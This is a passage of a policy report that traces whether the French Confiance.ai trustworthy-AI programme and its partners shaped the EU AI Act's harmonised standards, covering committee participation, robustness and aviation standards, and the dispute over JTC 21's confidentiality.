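| Fairness | prEN 18283, on bias | ALTAI; ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | ISO/IEC 25012 (2008) |
| Environmental impact | prEN 18287 | ALTAI |
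| Explainability | SC 42's ISO/IEC TS 6254; no separate part of EN 18229 | ALTAI |
| Usability | No matching title in JTC 21's main projects | ISO/IEC TR 24028 |
| Overall trust score | No matching title | None of these |

Explainability may still get some coverage in Part 2, because the JRC wanted the transparency standard to help users understand a system's outputs. An overall score would have been hard to add late. ETUC reported that in September 2025 the technical board postponed new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards had ended.

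The overlap doesn't show that JTC 21 borrowed from Confiance.ai, because two groups that read the same documents would probably come up with similar lists. Delaborde used ALTAI as an example of a trust tree, and the 2023 paper cites a series of ISO and IEC standards. AFNOR's list of priority characteristics also uses many of the same words.

A more distinctive feature would be better evidence, such as the programme's four branches, its use of the Choquet integral, or a robustness test built like the one for welds. None of these appears in the titles of the five parts or in the contents of Part 1. Parts 4 and 5 might still include something similar, but outsiders would struggle to find out who had suggested it, because the European Commission has said that JTC 21's minutes can't be shared broadly with the public for data protection and copyright reasons.

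### Spreading the method without a committee

The partners' other aim was to make their method a de facto standard. They founded the European Trustworthy AI Association in Brussels in September 2025, after a year of preparation led by Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales. The association took over more than 130 guidelines and 50 software tools from Confiance.ai, and is releasing the method and tools under open-source licences.

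The European Trustworthy AI Association compares AI today with software in the late 1960s, when projects ran late, cost too much and produced unreliable systems. Engineers responded with shared methods, and later methods such as Scrum spread largely through use. The association hopes to do something similar for AI.

The method could be useful under the Act, even though popularity would not give it a presumption of conformity. If harmonised standards leave providers to choose and justify their own metrics, as the JRC expected, many will look for ready-made tests, and free ones developed from engineering problems at Airbus and Renault would be attractive. The association had more than 30 member organisations and about 30 product releases by November 2025, but these figures don't show how many companies use the method routinely. The association is also still working on formal standards, through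 a working group that organises contributions to ISO and CEN-CENELEC.

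## Which standards the partners worked on, and what can be traced to the programme

The programme names no particular document in its claims about its standards work, so the only way to test them is to look at what individual partners did. The summary of the 2024 white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, calls Confiance.ai a "bidirectional partaker" in European regulation, meaning that the partners adapted their methods to the rules they expected and also contributed to those rules. IRT SystemX's March 2024 press release narrows the contribution to norms "regarding the risks set forth in the AI Act". It also mentions a 2022 agreement with VDE, a German technology organisation, to create a French-German responsible AI label, which is not a standard.

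Contributing to a standard can mean three things. The weakest is participation, where a partner's employee works on a committee. The next is submission, where someone gives the committee a definition, test or method that came out of the programme. The strongest is use, where the adopted standard contains that material. Participation is little evidence of the programme's influence, because companies like Airbus and Thales had their own reasons to follow AI standards and would probably have sent experts anyway.

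### Inria's expert

The best-documented expert is Lauriane Aufrant, who leads research on language processing for defence and security at Inria, the French computer science institute and a founding member of the programme. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded scheme that supports experts in standards work, lists her as a "convenor", which normally means the leader of a working group.

Aufrant lists work on accurate, transparent and explainable language systems, on AI logging, and on JTC 21's drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. The language work probably relates to SC 42's ISO/IEC 23282, which Portail Qualité lists as a standard on evaluation methods for accurate language processing systems.

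Her work on logging may have had more effect on the AI Act's standards, because it included ISO/IEC 24970, the SC 42 document that JTC 21's logging draft relies on. Anything she got into that document could become part of a harmonised standard.

She also worked on the quality management standard, now EN 18286, which is the only one the Commission has cited so far. The AI Act lets small companies adapt their quality management obligations, and Aufrant pushed for separate discussions of their situation, first in comments on a ballot and then in the working group. She wrote that this had helped but that small companies were still under-represented. Her account is unusually good evidence of what a partner's employee did in JTC 21.

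It is poor evidence for Confiance.ai, however. Aufrant doesn't mention the programme, and her subject, language processing, was marginal to it, since it appears in the white paper's summary only as experience with one use case. The argument about small companies didn't need a research result to support it either. Her case clearly counts as participation, but there is no sign that she submitted anything from the programme.

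### The CEA and the robustness standards

The CEA, another founding member, also worked on standards. François Terrier, a programme director at its digital systems institute, CEA-List, mentions the CEA's "participation in ISO and CEN/CENELEC committees" without naming people or documents. According to his paper *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), the CEA was also part of Adra-e, a European project that monitored and recommended AI standards in close coordination with the Commission. The paper discusses Confiance.ai separately, as a way for industry to develop a common approach. The CEA had started its own work on trusted AI in 2018, three years before the programme began.

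If the CEA influenced an international text, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is a likely candidate. The first part surveys existing methods. The second explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3*, a catalogue of documents from SC 42's working group on trustworthiness.

Formal methods are a CEA speciality. The tests on Renault's welds used a set of altered photos, whereas a formal analysis defines a range of changes, such as every brightness level between two limits, and tries to prove that none of them alters the answer. This gives more assurance than testing any number of photos, but the calculations can become unmanageable for large systems. Terrier reports that a formal analysis showed that an AI system dealing with broken anchor lines on Technip Energies' offshore drilling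 platforms would withstand realistic disturbances to its input data.

The first part is very unlikely to be linked to the programme, because it came out in 2021, when the programme was still in its first year, reviewing existing research and tools. The second part came out in 2023, so it could have used the programme's results. But the CEA had been working on formal methods for critical software long before Confiance.ai, and so had researchers in other countries. ISO and IEC don't credit individual contributors in their standards, so the published text doesn't show whether the CEA helped write it, let alone whether the CEA used work from the programme.

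### The French risk catalogue

AFNOR's clearest claim of influence concerns the catalogue of AI risks that France had proposed by 2022. Two years later, AFNOR and Hub France IA wrote that France was leading the European work on it. With a common catalogue, each provider would not have to identify the risks from scratch.

The catalogue seems to have become part of a larger project. In JTC 21's slides from 2024, CEN-CENELEC lists "AI Risk Management (and Risk Catalogue)" as a single "homegrown" European standard, due in 2026. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft.

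Confiance.ai's partners may have been able to contribute to a risk catalogue for the AI Act. IRT SystemX's press release specifically mentioned norms on risks, and CEA researchers were building a model of the risks that engineers should consider in the safety analysis and design of AI systems. Their work would have covered only part of the subject, because the catalogue also has to cover risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

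AFNOR and Hub France IA credit France with the catalogue but don't name a company or laboratory. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of French influence, but it doesn't show that a Confiance.ai partner even worked on it.

### A more direct route through aviation

In aviation, Confiance.ai could deal with a standards body directly instead of relying on AFNOR to present its arguments. In January 2022 it joined EUROCAE, a non-profit organisation whose aviation standards are used by regulators in Europe and elsewhere. EUROCAE (2022) announced that the two had also signed a memorandum of understanding.

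Confiance.ai's researchers were already in contact with WG-114, EUROCAE's working group on AI. Under the agreement, the two sides would exchange technical information and eventually propose joint recommendations. ActuIA reported that the programme's work could inform future standards, particularly on methods and on measuring performance. Two of its research projects were responsible for this, one on verifying and qualifying systems and the other on engineering processes. The programme's tools would also have to meet the most advanced European standards.

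Thales and Airbus, both founding members of the programme, co-chaired the working group WG-114, according to Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*. The group worked with G-34, a committee of the engineering society SAE, on AS6983, a standard for developing and certifying safety-related aviation products that contain AI.

Thales reproduces a diagram from Confiance.ai that shows machine learning development as a W. In the first V of the W, engineers turn a system's requirements into requirements for the model, prepare the data, then train and check the model. In the second, they install the finished model on its intended hardware, such as an aircraft computer, and check that the model still performs as it should.

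Even if AS6983 followed the same steps, that would not prove the programme's influence, because Thales attributes the W to guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published in 2021, Confiance.ai's first year. Fateh Kaakai, who co-wrote the Thales paper, had also co-written a 2022 article on a machine learning lifecycle for certification in aviation. It is hard to say where an idea started when the same specialists work for a company, a research programme and a standards group.

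This is still the strongest case of participation, because the programme itself joined the standards body and two of its founders led the relevant group. But an agreement to propose recommendations does not show that anyone submitted one. The AI Act also leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law, so this work is mostly separate from the harmonised standards that JTC 21 is writing.

| Work | Participation by a partner | Submission of a programme result | Use in an adopted standard |
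|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, quality management and other texts | Yes, Aufrant of Inria | Not shown | Not shown; EN 18286 is adopted |
| CEA's committee work | Yes, committees not specified | Not shown | Not shown |
| ISO/IEC 24029 on robustness | Possible, through the CEA | Not shown | Very unlikely in the first part; not shown in the second |
| Risk catalogue | Not shown; the work was French-led | Not shown | Not yet possible; prEN 18228 is a draft |
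| EUROCAE's aviation work | Yes, Thales, Airbus and the programme itself | Planned, but not shown | Not shown |

The programme came closest to a submission to SC 42 with Delaborde's 2022 plan to transfer its trust score there. JTC 21 was also open to such material. According to its slides, it would "build on research and open consortial specifications" where available. The slides' open-ended list of organisations whose work it might adapt includes IEEE, Gaia-X and BDVA, but not Confiance.ai.

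### The programme ended while the drafts were still changing

ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI* reports that Confiance.ai finished in September 2024, somewhat earlier than the "late 2024" IRT SystemX had announced. That month, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had adopted the proposals to start work on its quality management and conformity assessment standards. The committee circulated its working draft on trustworthiness to national experts only in November.

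The drafts then changed a good deal. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the standards' structure and scope, and how they fitted together, according to the European Commission. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the Commission also planned to check every requested standard before its public enquiry. A method that JTC 21 accepted in 2023 could easily have disappeared from the drafts by 2026.

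The programme could still have influenced the standards. A committee makes some of its most important choices early, such as what a standard will cover and how to divide up the subject. The programme was active during those early years for the drafts on risk and trustworthiness, and its partners' employees could keep using its results after it closed. The programme itself closed too early to make late contributions, but any early ones would be in working documents that the public can't see.

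### What the confidentiality rules hide

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved in the work. CEN and CENELEC also ask participants, in their code of conduct, not to reveal other people's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Even the drafts open to public enquiry don't show who proposed each clause.

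The online platform for JTC 21 shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer, according to the European Commission. An engineer from Thales and a researcher from the CEA would both appear only as AFNOR's experts, so the few Commission officials with access couldn't use the platform to count how many experts came from Confiance.ai's partners.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, tried to count the participants in JTC 21 by employer. Of the 143 people it identified, more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. It put these figures to the European Commission (2025), which replied that inclusiveness was a priority. In May 2025 the campaign group requested the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the working group on operational aspects, which is responsible for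 the risk and quality management standards. The Commission said in August that it did not hold the affiliations or receive the minutes directly.

By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies, especially Big Tech, dominated the work. Because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, the group also wanted them to be written as openly as laws are expected to be. It asked for public minutes and working documents, a list of experts' affiliations, and a rule requiring consultants to name their clients.

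The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts and minutes. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, saying their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI systems. In its view, industry has a central role because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards.

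This is a reasonable defence of letting industry take part, but a weak one for hiding who takes part. A company can have a legitimate interest in a standard and still disclose it. Naming experts' employers would not require the Commission to exclude anyone.

The Commission also disputed that companies dominate, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two counts may differ because of who answered the questionnaire, or because some consultants called themselves independent. Outsiders can't check, because CEN and CENELEC keep the results on their members' platform. Neither count measures who writes the text or whose arguments prevail. The working group on operational aspects is led by the organisation Small Business Standards, which is further evidence against dominance by large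 companies.

A better count by type of employer would not establish Confiance.ai's role either, because it would split the programme's partners across categories. Airbus and Thales would count as industry, and Inria and the CEA probably as research or public bodies. Together, the partners could have had a great deal of influence without standing out in any category.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted much of the Commission's case but kept pressing for more openness. In April 2026 she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the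 standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). Two days later her office announced the decision as a request for more transparency.

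Confiance.ai's former partners, such as Thales or the CEA, could probably disclose which of the programme's methods they submitted, to which committee and when, without waiting for the Commission to act. CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy generally lets contributors keep using their own material, as long as this does not harm the use of the joint text. The code of conduct protects other participants' identities but doesn't stop a company from disclosing its own role. Aufrant publicly described her work on several drafts while JTC 21 was still writing them.
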